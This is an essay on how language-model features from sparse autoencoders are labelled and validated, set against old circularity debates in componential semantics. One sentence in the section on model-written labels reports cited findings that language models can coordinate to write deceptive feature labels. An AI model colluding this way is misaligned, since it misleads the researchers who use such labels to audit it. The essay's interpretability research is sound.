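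Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method in two ways. For generative accuracy, a language model reads the label and writes new sentences, and a sentence counts as a success if it activates the feature at least half as strongly as the strongest known passage. Predictive accuracy is the simulation score on existing text. They used four layers in each of three models. Averaging their twelve results gives:

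| | Neuronpedia | SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Generative accuracy | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Predictive accuracy | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The Neuronpedia labels look only slightly worse when judged on existing text alone. But fewer than a third of the sentences written from the labels activated the labelled feature strongly enough, as we would expect if many of the labels are too broad.

Generative accuracy, in turn, can't detect labels that are too narrow. If a feature were active on every "n't" contraction, the label "can't" would still score perfectly, since every sentence written from it would activate the feature. The two measures therefore have to be used together. The evidence is also limited, since Han and colleagues tested only ten features per layer and SAGE used GPT-5 for every role.

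As SAGE's labels become more accurate, some of them turn into lists. The label for one feature names "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong", and excludes similar words such as "Amsterdam" and "hamster". Goodenough wanted to start with a list of relatives and find the conditions they had in common. Here, testing started with a general description and ended with a list, perhaps because the feature has no simpler description.

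### Features that miss their own examples

The problem can also lie in the feature rather than the label. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features without using labels. A language model read fifteen passages on which a feature was active and wrote ten new ones like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. For example, a feature that is active on passages about watermelons should also be active on a new one.

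Most features did well, but among 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 were active on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 of those on no more than a fifth. A label can therefore describe the known passages correctly and still be a poor basis for predicting whether the feature will be active on new ones.

To check that the new passages were good imitations, raters compared 62 failed ones with the originals. The set also included real examples and unrelated texts. One rater was an author of the paper, but none of the raters knew which kind of text each was. They rated 79% of the failed passages and 83% of the real examples indistinguishable from the originals, and judged only one failed passage unrelated.

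Tian and colleagues tested only features that occur fairly often and remain active when a passage is shortened. Of the 10,000 they sampled from an SAE with about a million features, 2,061 qualified, so the figure of 82 out of 1,347, about 6%, may not hold for the rest. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger SAEs, at 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about a million features and 0.92 to 0.94 for those with about 65,000. One known cause is feature absorption, in which a more specific feature is active in place of a general one.

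In early trials, the team gave the language model an automatically written label along with the passages. The new texts were then less likely to activate the feature than when the model had only the passages. The team thinks this happened because some labels were too general and imprecise.

### Labels for what a feature does

All these tests compare a label with what activates the feature. Some features are easier to describe by their effects. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but they could not find a simple description of the text that activates it. Its detection score was only 0.6.

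For such cases they propose an intervention score. The model generates some text normally and some with the feature's activity changed. The score is how much more probability a scorer assigns to the label after the changed text than after the normal text. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so a low score for a label about inputs doesn't show that the feature is meaningless.

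Khera, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, complains that researchers still validate features mostly by correlation and without a common standard. He proposes switching features off and testing statistically whether they are needed. His method lets the researcher stop at any sample size without producing too many false positives. It tests a feature's importance, so a feature with the wrong label could still pass.

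### Three experts and 16,384 features

Researchers have mostly checked labels by hand on samples of about a hundred features. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a visual interface that lets experts diagnose a whole dictionary, and tried it on 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma-2-9B. Each feature came with twenty passages and three labels from different explainers, and each label had three scores. The experts sorted the features into five categories:

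- *Well explained*: the labels match the pattern in the passages.
- *Missed syntax*: the labels overlook a surface pattern, such as a shared beginning of words.
- *Missed context*: the labels overlook a shared topic, domain or tone.
- *Noisy activation*: the passages have no common pattern to describe.
- *Incoherent splitting*: two features divide one concept without a clear boundary.

Three experts with one to three years of experience in interpretability each spent about two hours on the task. They found that 45% to 51% of the features were well explained and 43% to 46% were noisy. The labels missed syntax or context in only 5% to 9% of cases. If this is right, most failures come from the SAE, so better explainers would not help much.

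The team compared the experts with a score-only baseline, which applied the interface's default cut-offs to the scores without any human judgement. The percentages below are the share of features in each category that each method found:

| | Score-only baseline | Individual experts |
|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 84% | 55–75% |
| Noisy activation | 10% | 67–87% |
| Incoherent splitting | 77% | 23–44% |

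The baseline found only 10% of the noisy features and classed 58% of them as well explained. This is the best evidence so far that a check based on label scores alone can pass features for which there is nothing to describe. However, the default cut-off for a good label was an average score of 0.35, which is below the 0.5 that guessing should give. A stricter cut-off might have caught more noisy features, but it would presumably also have rejected some good labels.

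The figures for the whole dictionary are less reliable than they appear. The three experts assigned a final category by hand to only 88, 85 and 106 features respectively. For each expert, a classifier trained on that expert's judgements then labelled the rest, more than 99% of the dictionary. These labels depend on the assumption that features with similar scores and statistics belong in the same category.

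To measure how good these decisions were, Kim and colleagues made a reference set from the 233 features that at least one expert had categorised by hand. The language model Claude Opus 4.8 and one of the paper's authors labelled the features separately, and the author then consulted the model's reasons before choosing the final labels. Neither saw the experts' labels. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the set reflects one author's interpretation of the categories and is not independent ground truth.

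They used macro-F1, which combines how many of a category's features a method finds with how often it is right when it assigns that category. The score is then averaged over the five categories. The individual experts scored 0.37 to 0.41, hardly better than the baseline's 0.36. The experts' own decisions scored 0.60 to 0.65, but the classifiers' decisions scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The reference set contains many ambiguous features, because the interface selected such features for the experts to inspect, so the classifiers may do better on the rest of the dictionary. But relying on the category they assign to any particular feature would be unwise.

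The noisy category may also be too large. Kim and colleagues concede that features with several meanings and features best described by their effects may need a category of their own. An expert who looked only at the passages for the reputation feature might well have called it noisy.

### "Sta" and "state"

Testing labels one at a time cannot detect an arbitrary boundary between two features. In the DECODE study, one feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and another was active only on "state". The labels were accurate, including one that mentioned references to "state". But the first feature appeared to cover every word beginning with "sta" except "state", and the expert who compared the two features judged the boundary between them arbitrary.

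We could defend the second feature, since "state" is a common word with meanings of its own, but the gap in the first is harder to defend. A label such as "words beginning with 'sta'" would score well on most passages, and we see the exception only when we compare the features.

European structuralists would have started with that comparison, which the scoring procedure leaves out. Comparing every pair is impractical because 16,384 features make about 134 million pairs. Kim and colleagues therefore compared only features with similar directions. The experts found between 18 and 57 features with this problem, but these are probably underestimates because the experts caught so few of the reference cases.

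### When labellers agree

Kim and colleagues treat agreement among explainers as a sign that a label is reliable, much as social scientists have several people code the same interviews. The strength of this evidence depends on why the explainers agree. If each of three explainers misses the real pattern 30% of the time, all three miss it in 2.7% of cases when their mistakes are independent, but in as many as 30% when the mistakes have a common cause. Someone who saw only that the labels agreed could not tell whether the mistakes were independent.

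Explainers may agree on a label because language models learn from much the same text, and because explainers often see only the passages that activate a feature most strongly. Kim and colleagues recognise that agreement may reflect shared biases, and add the scores as a second kind of evidence. But one model, Llama, served as both an explainer and the scorer for fuzzing and detection. Kim and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no task gives a model less room to favour its own labels than an open question about quality would. That seems reasonable, though it doesn't help with mistakes that the explainer and scorer both make.

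The experts' agreement raises the same question. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two people agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two experts each call half the features well explained and the other half noisy, they would agree on half of them by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. The three pairs of experts had kappas from .481 to .663, which researchers usually describe as moderate to substantial. But only 33 features received a final category by hand from more than one expert, so these kappas are probably based on very few cases.

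The experts differed mainly in how strict they were about calling a feature well explained and not noisy. Combining all three raised macro-F1 to 0.62, but little of the gain came from consulting several people. Replacing the classifiers' guesses with decisions made by hand produced a net gain of 158 correct labels, while majority voting produced 9. The group did no better than the experts' individual decisions by hand.

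The experts were not independent of the machines either. All three had the same half-hour tutorial, with examples of each category, and the interface showed them a summary of where the explainers agreed. One expert usually read this summary before the passages. For one feature the summary was "missing", and the expert, finding few matches, decided that the labels needed revision. Later the expert noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and changed the verdict to well explained. The same expert reversed two other decisions in the same way. The two who looked at the passages first made no such reversals, which suggests that people should form their own view before seeing the labels.

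Agreement between explainers is still some evidence for a label, but it is weaker than a prediction that could have failed. Even if three explainers had all labelled the Qwen feature "n't contractions", a single sentence with "won't" would have counted against the label. Some explainers, such as the one in *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), use a feature's direction instead of passages, so they are less likely to share mistakes that come from the choice of passages.

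Even so, someone has to think of alternatives such as "won't". If the same language model proposes the label and writes the test sentences, it may leave out the same alternatives both times. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi's method is less prone to this problem because it looks for sentences that resemble those that activate the feature, instead of relying on a model to generate exceptions. But someone still has to choose the measure of resemblance.

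## What was circular about the features of componential analysis?

Componential analysts also had trouble ensuring that the person who wrote a description was not the one who judged it. Critics often conflated this problem with the complaint that [+MALE] is only the English word *male* in capitals. Both complaints are about circularity, but they call for different remedies.

The complaint about the capitalised features concerns definitional circularity, or explaining a word with a term the reader must already understand in the same way. Someone who doesn't know what *male* means learns very little about *man* from [+MALE]. The complaint about the judge concerns evidential circularity, or checking an analysis with the same judgement, or the same kind of judge, that produced it.

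An analysis can have one fault without the other. [±RED] and [±YELLOW] repeat the words they are meant to explain, but an analyst could still test [±RED] by showing other people paint samples and asking which ones they call red. Conversely, Goodenough's even-or-odd variable for Moala repeats no kinship word in any language, but the evidence for it would have been circular if he had been the only judge of whether Moalans think in those terms.

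### How a word becomes a component

Lipka (1979), in *Semantic Components of English Nouns and Verbs and Their Justification*, describes Baumgärtner's 1967 method for finding components. It starts with two German sentences, *Der Mann läuft über die Straße* ("the man runs across the street") and *Der Mann geht schnell über die Straße* ("the man walks quickly across the street"). If competent speakers accept the second as a paraphrase of the first, the linguist treats the German word *schnell* ("quickly") as a component of *laufen* ("run"). As far as Lipka knew, nobody else had explicitly discussed this step from word to component by 1972.

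Promoting *schnell* to a component changes its status, but we still have to know the same things to understand it. Strictly speaking, this is not yet circular, since we have explained *laufen* with *schnell* and not the other way round. The difficulty comes when someone asks what the component means.

Bochkarev, in *Status of Semantic Features*, illustrates the circularity with *bachelor*, which Katz analysed as a physical object that is living, human, male, adult and never married. Each component is also a word, and most can be split again. *Human* becomes "living being" plus "capable of thought", and *adult* involves age and sexual maturity. A language has a finite number of words, so if the components are always words, the splitting must either return to a word already used or stop at one left unexplained. The main defenders of features chose to stop, though they disagreed about where.

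### Lewis's objection

In *General Semantics* (1970), the philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known version of the complaint about definitions. He was attacking the theory Katz developed with Fodor and then with Paul Postal, in which features appear as "semantic markers" such as (Human) and (Male). Lewis treated the markers as the vocabulary of an artificial language, which he called Markerese. On this view, assigning markers to an English sentence translates it into Markerese, and we can know the translation without knowing when the sentence would be true. Lewis thought that a theory without truth conditions was not semantics. He added that a translation into Latin might serve as well, except that the designers of Markerese could make it less ambiguous and more logical.

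Renaming the features of *man*, *woman*, *boy* and *girl* shows what he meant. Suppose [±MALE] becomes [±ZOG] and [±ADULT] becomes [±PLIM], while the pluses and minuses stay the same. A foreigner who studies the new table can work out that *man* and *boy* have something in common, that *man* and *girl* differ in both respects, and that *that girl is a man* contradicts itself. But the foreigner still couldn't tell which people the word *man* applies to.

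Lewis wanted a meaning to do that job. In his system, the meaning of a common noun includes a function that takes a possible situation, with a time, a place and a speaker, and returns the set of things the noun applies to, such as the set of pigs for *pig*. An adjective needs a function that turns one noun meaning into another. An alleged Communist, for example, is not something that is both alleged and a Communist, so a bundle of features joined by "and" would give the wrong meaning.

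He accepted that his own account still relied on language, because no language can serve as its own complete metalanguage and anyone who describes the meanings of one language has to use another. He also conceded that his functions are not whole meanings, because all tautologies have the same function but not the same meaning. He objected that Katz's markers lead only to more symbols, when a theory of meaning should also connect symbols with things that are not symbols.

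### Katz's reply

Katz and Fodor had already said in their first paper that a marker such as (Human) is "not an English word, but a construct represented by one". They compared it to scientific terms such as *atom* and *gene*. Begley, in *Atomism and semantics in the philosophy of Jerrold Katz*, traces this comparison through Katz's career and thinks it defeats Lewis's objection.

Katz answered Lewis in 1975 with an example from chemistry. Someone can copy the diagram of a methane molecule, a C with four Hs around it, without knowing what it shows about the bonds between the atoms. The diagram is still a hypothesis about how methane is built, not a translation of methane, and a person who knows the theory can understand it. Katz said the same of a "reading", his term for the arrangement of markers that represents a meaning. He granted that we can know which reading belongs to a sentence without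 knowing what the sentence means, but only because we can apply the rules mechanically without having learned the theory that interprets them.

He also argued that translation works in both directions, whereas a sentence has a reading but is not, in turn, a reading of that reading. This argument is weak, because dictionary definitions also work in only one direction, and we still can't understand a definition without knowing the words in it.

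The comparison with chemistry is better, but it fails for individual symbols. Chemists can explain H without relying on anyone's grasp of the word *hydrogen*, because they can isolate the gas, weigh it and burn it. Katz had no similar way to explain (Male). His theory gives the marker a role in relations between words, but the foreigner could learn those relations from [±ZOG]. On primitive markers, he quoted Gottlob Frege's remark that nobody can define what is logically simple, and that a writer can only give hints until the reader understands the name as intended. The obvious hint for (Male) is the English word *male*.

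So Katz was right that markers do more than translate, but he didn't show that they explain meaning without presupposing other meanings. For example, his markers for *red* and *blue* both contain (Colour), and a rule makes different markers of this kind exclude each other. The theory therefore predicts that *the spot is red and blue* is contradictory, which a translation into Latin wouldn't explain. But the part of the reading that separates red from blue is only a name, so it doesn't explain what red is.

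Begley also cites the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who argued in 1974 that Lewis's argument applies to truth conditions too. We may know that *all mimsy were the borogoves* is true if and only if all mimsy were the borogoves, and still have no idea what it means. This is a fair point against anyone who states truth conditions by repeating the sentence. But it doesn't defend the markers, since it shows only that a theory of truth conditions can be equally empty if we don't understand the language it is stated in.

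### What a definition can do without reaching the world

David Pitt, a philosopher who has revised and extended Katz's system, accepts more of Lewis's premises than Katz did. In *On Markerese*, Pitt says that the English words inside the brackets are only memory aids. The markers themselves stand for senses, which he takes to be abstract objects independent of any mind or language. He agrees that markers need interpreting, but says the same is true of every formal notation, including first-order logic. He thinks the notation is meant instead to display the structure of a meaning.

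That structure can record differences that a plain list of conditions joined by "and" leaves out. For example, "parallelogram" and "four-sided" are both part of the meaning of "rectangle", but a rectangle is a kind of parallelogram and not a kind of "four-sided". A plain list gives the two the same status. Katz's readings are trees, and in Pitt's version the position of a marker in the tree records the difference. Katz pointed out that if we merely numbered the meanings of words, we couldn't show why *open* and *closed* are opposites while *open* and *destroy* are only different.

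Pitt (1999) wrote *In defense of definitions* mainly in reply to Fodor, who had by then turned against definitions. Pitt distinguishes two ways a definition might affect what a word applies to. It might assign things in the world to the word, or it might only constrain that assignment. Pitt claims only that definitions constrain it. For example, if *father* means *male parent*, the two expressions must apply to the same people, however *male* and *parent* are connected to the world.

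This is a good defence of definitions, but it gives up what Lewis was asking for, because Pitt leaves the connection with the world to some other theory, perhaps a causal one. He also concedes that some words have no definition, since there is nothing we can add to *coloured* to get *blue*. He is right, however, that giving up definitions would make the problem bigger. A theory without definitions has to connect every word in the dictionary with the world, rather than just a few hundred undefined ones.

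### Quine's circle

W. V. Quine had raised a more general difficulty in 1951, when he attacked the idea that some sentences are analytic, meaning true purely because of what their words mean. The usual example is *all bachelors are unmarried*. If we replace *bachelor* with *unmarried man*, we get a truth of logic, *all unmarried men are unmarried*. But we may do this only if the two expressions are synonyms, and Quine asked what makes them synonyms.

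A dictionary can't explain what makes *bachelor* and *unmarried man* synonymous, because its editors were reporting that the two already meant the same. It also isn't enough that we can exchange them without making a true sentence false. In many sentences we can do the same with *creature with a heart* and *creature with a kidney*, which apply to the same animals but differ in meaning. We can tell the two cases apart using the word "necessarily", since bachelors are necessarily unmarried but creatures with hearts don't necessarily have kidneys. But to understand "necessarily" in this sense, we already need to know which sentences are analytic.

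A componential analyst relies on the same distinction. English speakers believe that bachelors are male and that they are less than three metres tall, but the analyst assigns a feature only for the first belief. The analyst will explain this by saying that *female bachelor* is a contradiction and *three-metre bachelor* is merely unlikely. But a contradiction in this sense is a phrase that can't apply to anything because of what its words mean, so the explanation is inside Quine's circle.

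Katz thought the circle was harmless. He compared "what is meaning?" with "what are numbers?", which mathematicians didn't have to answer before they could explain sums and primes. In *Common Sense in Semantics*, Katz (1982) starts with cases that any speaker finds clear. For example, *people sometimes procrastinate* has a meaning and *falsehoods sometimes procrastinate* doesn't. From these he defines further notions, such as redundancy. A phrase is redundant if it means the same as its main word alone, so *naked nude* is redundant and *naked nudist* isn't. According to Pitt, Quine conceded that Katz's arguments from linguistics had some force against him.

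Scientific terms are often defined by one another, which is harmless as long as evidence that doesn't depend on those definitions could show that the theory is wrong. In Katz's theory, that evidence is speakers' intuitions, so the strength of his answer to Quine depends on how good those intuitions are as evidence.

### The analyst as judge

Katz was unusually open in calling intuition "both our initial source and final arbiter in questions of grammatical fact". He held that no other kind of evidence could overturn a clear intuition. If an experimenter used pauses in people's breathing to locate clause boundaries, for example, and the results conflicted with clear intuitions, Katz would reject the results.

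This is less worrying when the intuition is about a sentence, because any English speaker can judge as well as Katz could whether *falsehoods sometimes procrastinate* makes sense. Other speakers can also check Goodenough's test of *uncle* by judging which word is right when one condition changes.

An intuition about the analysis is different. When Goodenough served as his own informant in 1965, he reported that he could think in either of his two models of the nuclear family. He had invented both models and practised using them, so his report is unsurprising, and nobody else was in a position to dispute it.

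Even judgements about sentences don't always settle an analysis. Katz and Smith attached *human*, *adult*, *male* and *unmarried* directly to *physical object* in their reading of *bachelor*. Pitt attaches *adult*, *male* and *animal* to *organism*, then *human* to *animal* and *unmarried* to *human*. He reasons that phrases such as *male planet* and *human toaster* make no sense, which suggests to him that only organisms can be male and only animals can be human. Someone else might find *male planet* meaningful but false of every planet. Pitt and Katz shared a theory and a language, but they still arrived at different trees when they consulted their intuitions.

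Lipka wanted firmer support. He regarded components as constructs of the linguist's metalanguage and insisted that linguists justify them objectively. He relied on three kinds of evidence. The first is the form of words: *lioness* has a suffix for the female, and nobody has to consult an intuition about features to see it. The second is paraphrase, which more than one speaker must accept. The third is a test with *but* and *so*, which he used to check a component that the linguist had already proposed:

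| Sentence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| She zipped up the dress, but it is closed. | odd |
| She zipped up the dress, but it is not closed. | odd |
| She zipped up the dress, so it is closed. | acceptable |

The first sentence is odd because *but* signals a surprise where there is none, and the second because it contradicts itself. Together, the three sentences support giving *zip up* the component [+CLOSED].

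The test reduces evidential circularity, because people who have never heard of components can judge the sentences, and their judgements may differ from what the linguist expected. It doesn't answer Quine's objection, though. *It is a whale, but it is not a mammal* sounds wrong to anyone who knows some zoology, and their reaction doesn't show whether the sentence contradicts the meaning of *whale* or just gets a fact about whales wrong. The form of words is also limited as evidence. Lipka noted that *-ize* corresponds to CAUSE in *legalize* but to BECOME in *materialize*, and that splitting *dishwasher* into *dish*, *wash* and *-er* leaves all three parts unexplained.

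Pitt suggests adding reaction times as evidence. If one of two redundant expressions has a more complex analysis than the other, people might take measurably longer over it. Reaction times are at least independent of the analyst's intuitions. But anyone who follows Katz's rule would have to ignore them whenever they conflicted with a clear intuition, and would then lose most of the benefit of that independence.

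### Ending in ordinary words

Katz had insisted that markers are not English words, but the linguist Anna Wierzbicka concluded that a description of meaning has to end in ordinary words and that linguists should choose them carefully. Her approach is called Natural Semantic Metalanguage. According to *Bad Arguments Against Semantic Primitives* (Goddard, 1998), it starts from the idea that features and logical symbols are unclear until someone explains them in ordinary language.

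The method replaces each complex word with a paraphrase that contains only simpler meanings. This rules out circles, because no meaning can be simpler than itself. The chain of paraphrases must therefore end in words that nobody can define, which Wierzbicka calls semantic primes. They include *I*, *someone*, *want*, *know*, *good*, *because* and *not*. The list had 13 or 14 primes in 1972 (accounts differ) and about 60 in 1998, and it now has 65. *Male* is not among them, so [+MALE] would itself need a paraphrase.

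In Wierzbicka's paraphrase of *lie*, which Goddard reproduces, X says something to Y that X knows isn't true, in order to make Y think it is. A last line adds that people consider this bad. For *break*, X does something to a thing, which causes something to happen to it, and afterwards it is no longer one thing. These paraphrases are easier to understand than a row of pluses and minuses, and they handle relations between people and things, which features handle badly.

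Wierzbicka and Goddard fully accept the definitional complaint about the primes. A person who doesn't understand *want* or *know* can learn nothing from their paraphrases. They claim only that there are few such words and that every language has them.

It isn't certain that the number of primes is small enough to work with. ISKO's encyclopaedia entry *Semantic primitives* tries to paraphrase *sugar* without *mouth* or *sweet*, neither of which is a prime. The result is roughly a small thing that makes people feel something good when they eat it. That also describes a raspberry, and *eat* isn't a prime either. The school has a reasonable answer in semantic molecules, which are complex meanings that can be used in further paraphrases once the primes have explained them. Goddard treats *animal* as one in his later survey, and *mouth* could presumably be another.

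The list also seems to have been changed to fit the paraphrases. The paraphrase of *lie* needs the word *true*, which was only a candidate in 1998 but has since become a prime. Katz would have accepted this, since he thought that linguists could discover the primitives only by writing dictionary entries and seeing which primitives the entries needed. But it means that a successful paraphrase is weak evidence for the list.

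ISKO reports a more awkward objection from Blumczynski, who admires Wierzbicka's work but rejects her method. Blumczynski argues that ordinary words have several senses and each prime uses only one, so Wierzbicka's *know* and *feel* are technical terms that look like ordinary words. If so, readers need more than everyday English to understand the primes, and Wierzbicka's method is closer to Katz's than it appears.

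The primes have an advantage over most features because evidence from other languages can count against them. Critics have claimed that the Australian language Pitjantjatjara has no separate word for "think", because one verb, *kulini*, covers thinking, listening and heeding. Goddard replies that the verb has three senses, each with its own grammatical construction. Lounsbury similarly split a kinship term into two words when it didn't fit a single definition. But Goddard's split is supported by grammatical evidence that is independent of his theory and that other linguists can check.

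### Why kinship was the favourable case

Goodenough thought that students of kinship had a fairly well-developed metalanguage for describing how relatives are connected, as well as a notation for the relatives themselves. To go beyond kinship, anthropologists would first have to develop suitable notations, which he called an arduous task. He presented this as a practical matter, but it also helps to explain why the definitional complaint does so little damage to his own work and so much elsewhere, although he didn't draw that conclusion.

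Moalan has different words for two kinds of uncle. Goodenough's variable is whether the chain of relatives, leaving out the youngest generation, has an even or odd number of sibling or cousin pairs who differ in sex. A father and his brother are the same sex, so the number is zero, which is even, and the word is *tamaqu*, the same as for a father. A mother and her brother differ in sex, so the number is one, which is odd, and the word is *vugoqu*. To apply the rule, we need to know who is whose parent and what sex they are, but not any Moalan kinship terms.

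Critics could still call the notation circular because its abbreviations stand for English words such as *mother* and *brother*. But the relationships they record can be described without those words. We can replace "mother's brother" with "male who has the same parents as one's female parent", and we could usually identify him from a register of births. *Parent* and *male* remain unexplained, and societies differ over whether adoption makes someone a parent. But neither term depends on the word *uncle*, so using them to explain *uncle* is not circular.

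An analysis of this kind also meets most of Lewis's demand. It states what must be true for one person to be another's *vugoqu*, which is a truth condition. Lewis objected to markers that Katz and Postal had not connected to anything outside language, whereas Goodenough's conditions were about births, marriages and sexes.

Most words are harder to check independently. Goddard's paraphrase of *happy* compares a person's feeling with that of someone who thinks that good things have happened, that they wanted such things, and that they want nothing else now. No register records such thoughts and feelings, so a speaker can check the paraphrase only against their own understanding of *happy*. *Chair* falls in between, because we can usually count an object's legs without first deciding what a chair is.

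An independent notation can avoid circularity in describing a word's meaning without showing that the meaning has parts. For example, a researcher can use a chart of numbered colour samples to record which ones a speaker calls red, and so describe the range of *red* without using the word. But the result is a region on the chart rather than a bundle of features.

Even for kinship, the notation can show only whether a definition covers the right relatives, not which of two analyses is better when both cover the same ones.

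### When a circle does harm

A dictionary that defines every word it uses must contain circles. Because the number of words is finite, if we keep looking up a word from the last definition, we eventually meet a word again. People still learn from dictionaries because they already understand many of the words and usually reach one of them before any word repeats.

Componential definitions can be useful in the same way. A learner of English who knows *male*, *adult* and *horse* can learn *stallion* from them, and a linguist can use them to explain why *female stallion* is contradictory. Both uses work even though *male* is itself an English word. The size of the circle doesn't matter much either, as long as the reader knows a word in it.

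Circularity is a problem when readers must already know a word to understand its explanation, as with [±RED] for *red*. It is also a problem when a theorist claims more for features than a dictionary claims for its definitions, for example that they explain how words come to mean anything, or how a child without language could learn words. Lewis's objection is decisive against such claims, and neither Katz's nor Pitt's defence answers it. A better notation might help if it connects the features to something people can identify without knowing the words.

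Evidential circularity has no such harmless everyday form, but it comes in degrees. A linguist who relies on their own judgement that *female stallion* is contradictory runs little risk, because millions of other speakers could disagree and don't. The risk grows when the judgement is about the features themselves, or when the people judging have learned the theory. Goodenough compared the modifiers that kinship words accept, and his comparison would have failed if other speakers had said *great-father* or *step-uncle* as readily as *great-uncle* and *stepfather*. There was no such test of his report that he could think in both of his models.

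## Is it circular for a language model to label a language model's features?

Definitional circularity does much less harm to feature labels than it did to componential analysis. If an explainer labels a feature "Korean text" and someone later finds that the feature is also active on Japanese, the label was wrong. Nobody could have found that [+MALE] also applied to women, because a component that did would not have been [+MALE].

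A label is a hypothesis about something that exists without it, and neither literature distinguishes the two. The name of a probe is also a hypothesis, since Klein's probes for service responded to the food as well. Readers still need to know what Korean is to understand the label "Korean text", but this circularity is as harmless as a dictionary's. Lewis's objection that markers lead only to more symbols doesn't apply to a label that we can check against recorded activity.

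Evidential circularity is harder to remove, because one language model usually writes the label and another tests it. Kim and colleagues call this a self-referential loop and cite findings that language models can coordinate to write deceptive labels.

### How two models can accept the same wrong label

The method is not completely circular, since a computer compares the scorer's predictions with the feature's real activity. A wrong label can still pass if the test passages contain no counterexamples, or if the explainer and the scorer use a word in the same unusual way.

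Suppose a feature is active only on contracts and other legal documents. The explainer labels it "formal writing" because its training text often used "formal" for legal language. The scorer was trained on much the same text and uses the word in the same way.

| Passage | Feature active? | Scorer's prediction | Human reader's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| a lease | yes | yes | yes |
| terms of sale | yes | yes | yes |
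| a letter of condolence | no | no | yes |
| an ambassador's speech | no | no | yes |
| a recipe | no | no | no |
| a chat about football | no | no | no |

Using the other model's label, the scorer gets all six passages right, while the human reader gets four. The label is wrong in ordinary English, since the letter and the speech are formal too. Adding more passages of these kinds wouldn't reveal the error, because the scorer would keep getting them right.

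Mismatches this large are probably not typical, since people's ratings agreed fairly well with the automatic scores in Paulo and colleagues' tests. But smaller mismatches could easily go unnoticed.

### Training a model to describe itself

An explainer normally sees only passages of text. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, gave it direct access to the target, the model under study. They trained language models to answer three kinds of question:

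- What activates a given direction? The correct answers were Neuronpedia's labels for SAE features of Llama-3.1-8B.
- How does the output change if researchers replace one activation with the activation from a different input? For example, they run the target on "Paris is the capital of", insert an activation from "Rome is the capital of", and see whether the answer changes from France to Italy.
- How does the answer to a multiple-choice question change without a hint such as "Hint: A"? The researchers run the target with the hint and without it.

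For the first task, the explainer receives the direction itself in the place where a word's numbers would normally go. A judge model then compares the explainer's label with Neuronpedia's. Li, Guo and colleagues also computed simulation scores, and tested the explainers on whole activations, which they had not seen in training. All scores are out of 100:

| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Agreement with Neuronpedia | Simulation, SAE features | Simulation, whole activations |
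|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| copying the label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |

For the other two tasks, the main target was Qwen3-8B. After training, Qwen exactly predicted the result of replacing an activation in 64% of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 54%. On the hint task, Qwen scored 83% and Llama 58%. Without the training, Qwen scored only 5% and 9% on the two tasks, so it had no useful ability to describe itself beforehand.

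Li, Guo and colleagues conclude that models have "privileged access" to their own internals. They mean that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than other models trained to explain them.

### Privileged access or a shared code?

"Privileged access" suggests the kind of knowledge people have of their own headaches, which nobody else can have in the same way. The results for features support a weaker claim, because Llama-3-8B, a different model, explains Llama-3.1-8B's features just as well as Llama-3.1-8B does.

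The results for the larger Llama support the same conclusion. Its activations are longer lists of numbers than the target's, so a linear map has to convert the target's directions before the larger model can take them as input. The larger model did worse than Qwen when that map started from random values, but it did nearly as well as the target on features when the researchers first trained the map to align the two models' activations (the "aligned" row). Li, Guo and colleagues also find that explainers do better when their activations resemble the target's.

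The gap between Llama and Qwen also shrinks with more training. After training on 0.8% of the features, Llama's agreement with Neuronpedia was about 54 and Qwen's was about 25. With all the training data, the gap was six points. We should expect this if Qwen first has to learn a code that Llama has already learned.

A shared code therefore explains most of the advantage on features. It may not explain all of it, since the aligned 70B model stayed well behind on whole activations. However, a linear map could lose too much information there. The hint task may have an even simpler explanation. Whether Qwen follows a hint presumably depends on whether it knows the answer. A copy of Qwen knows much the same answers, so it could make similar predictions without access to Qwen's internal states.

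The feature task is also circular in its own way, because Li, Guo and colleagues trained both the explainer and the model that simulated activity on Neuronpedia's labels, most of which come from language models that read passages. The trained explainer's labels scored slightly higher than Neuronpedia's (45.1 against 43.3), so training seems to have removed some of the noise in individual labels, but it probably didn't remove mistakes that all the labels share. The other two tasks avoid this problem because their right answers come from running the target model.

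### From a direction to a label

SAEVerbalizer, Meng and colleagues' system, also works from directions. It adds a feature's direction, scaled to suit the size of the activations, to a language model's activations at one layer while the model processes a fixed instruction to explain the feature. The later layers, which the team trained for this purpose, then produce a label. The system uses no passages at this stage.

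Meng and colleagues trained it on 12,000 to 48,000 of Neuronpedia's labels per SAE, after a judge model filtered out the poor ones. They scored it by the share of unseen features for which another judge model decided that the new label agreed with Neuronpedia's. The best version, built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, reached 52% on ordinary test features and 56% on features that passed a stricter filter. The smallest model reached about 5% at its deepest layer.

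Meng and colleagues wanted to get beyond superficial labels that describe what passages have in common, but they trained and tested SAEVerbalizer on labels of that kind. A perfect score would therefore mean reproducing them. The training data can also reintroduce biases in the choice of passages, which SAEVerbalizer might seem to avoid. Where its label differs from Neuronpedia's, its label could be the better one. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't establish that a label is correct.

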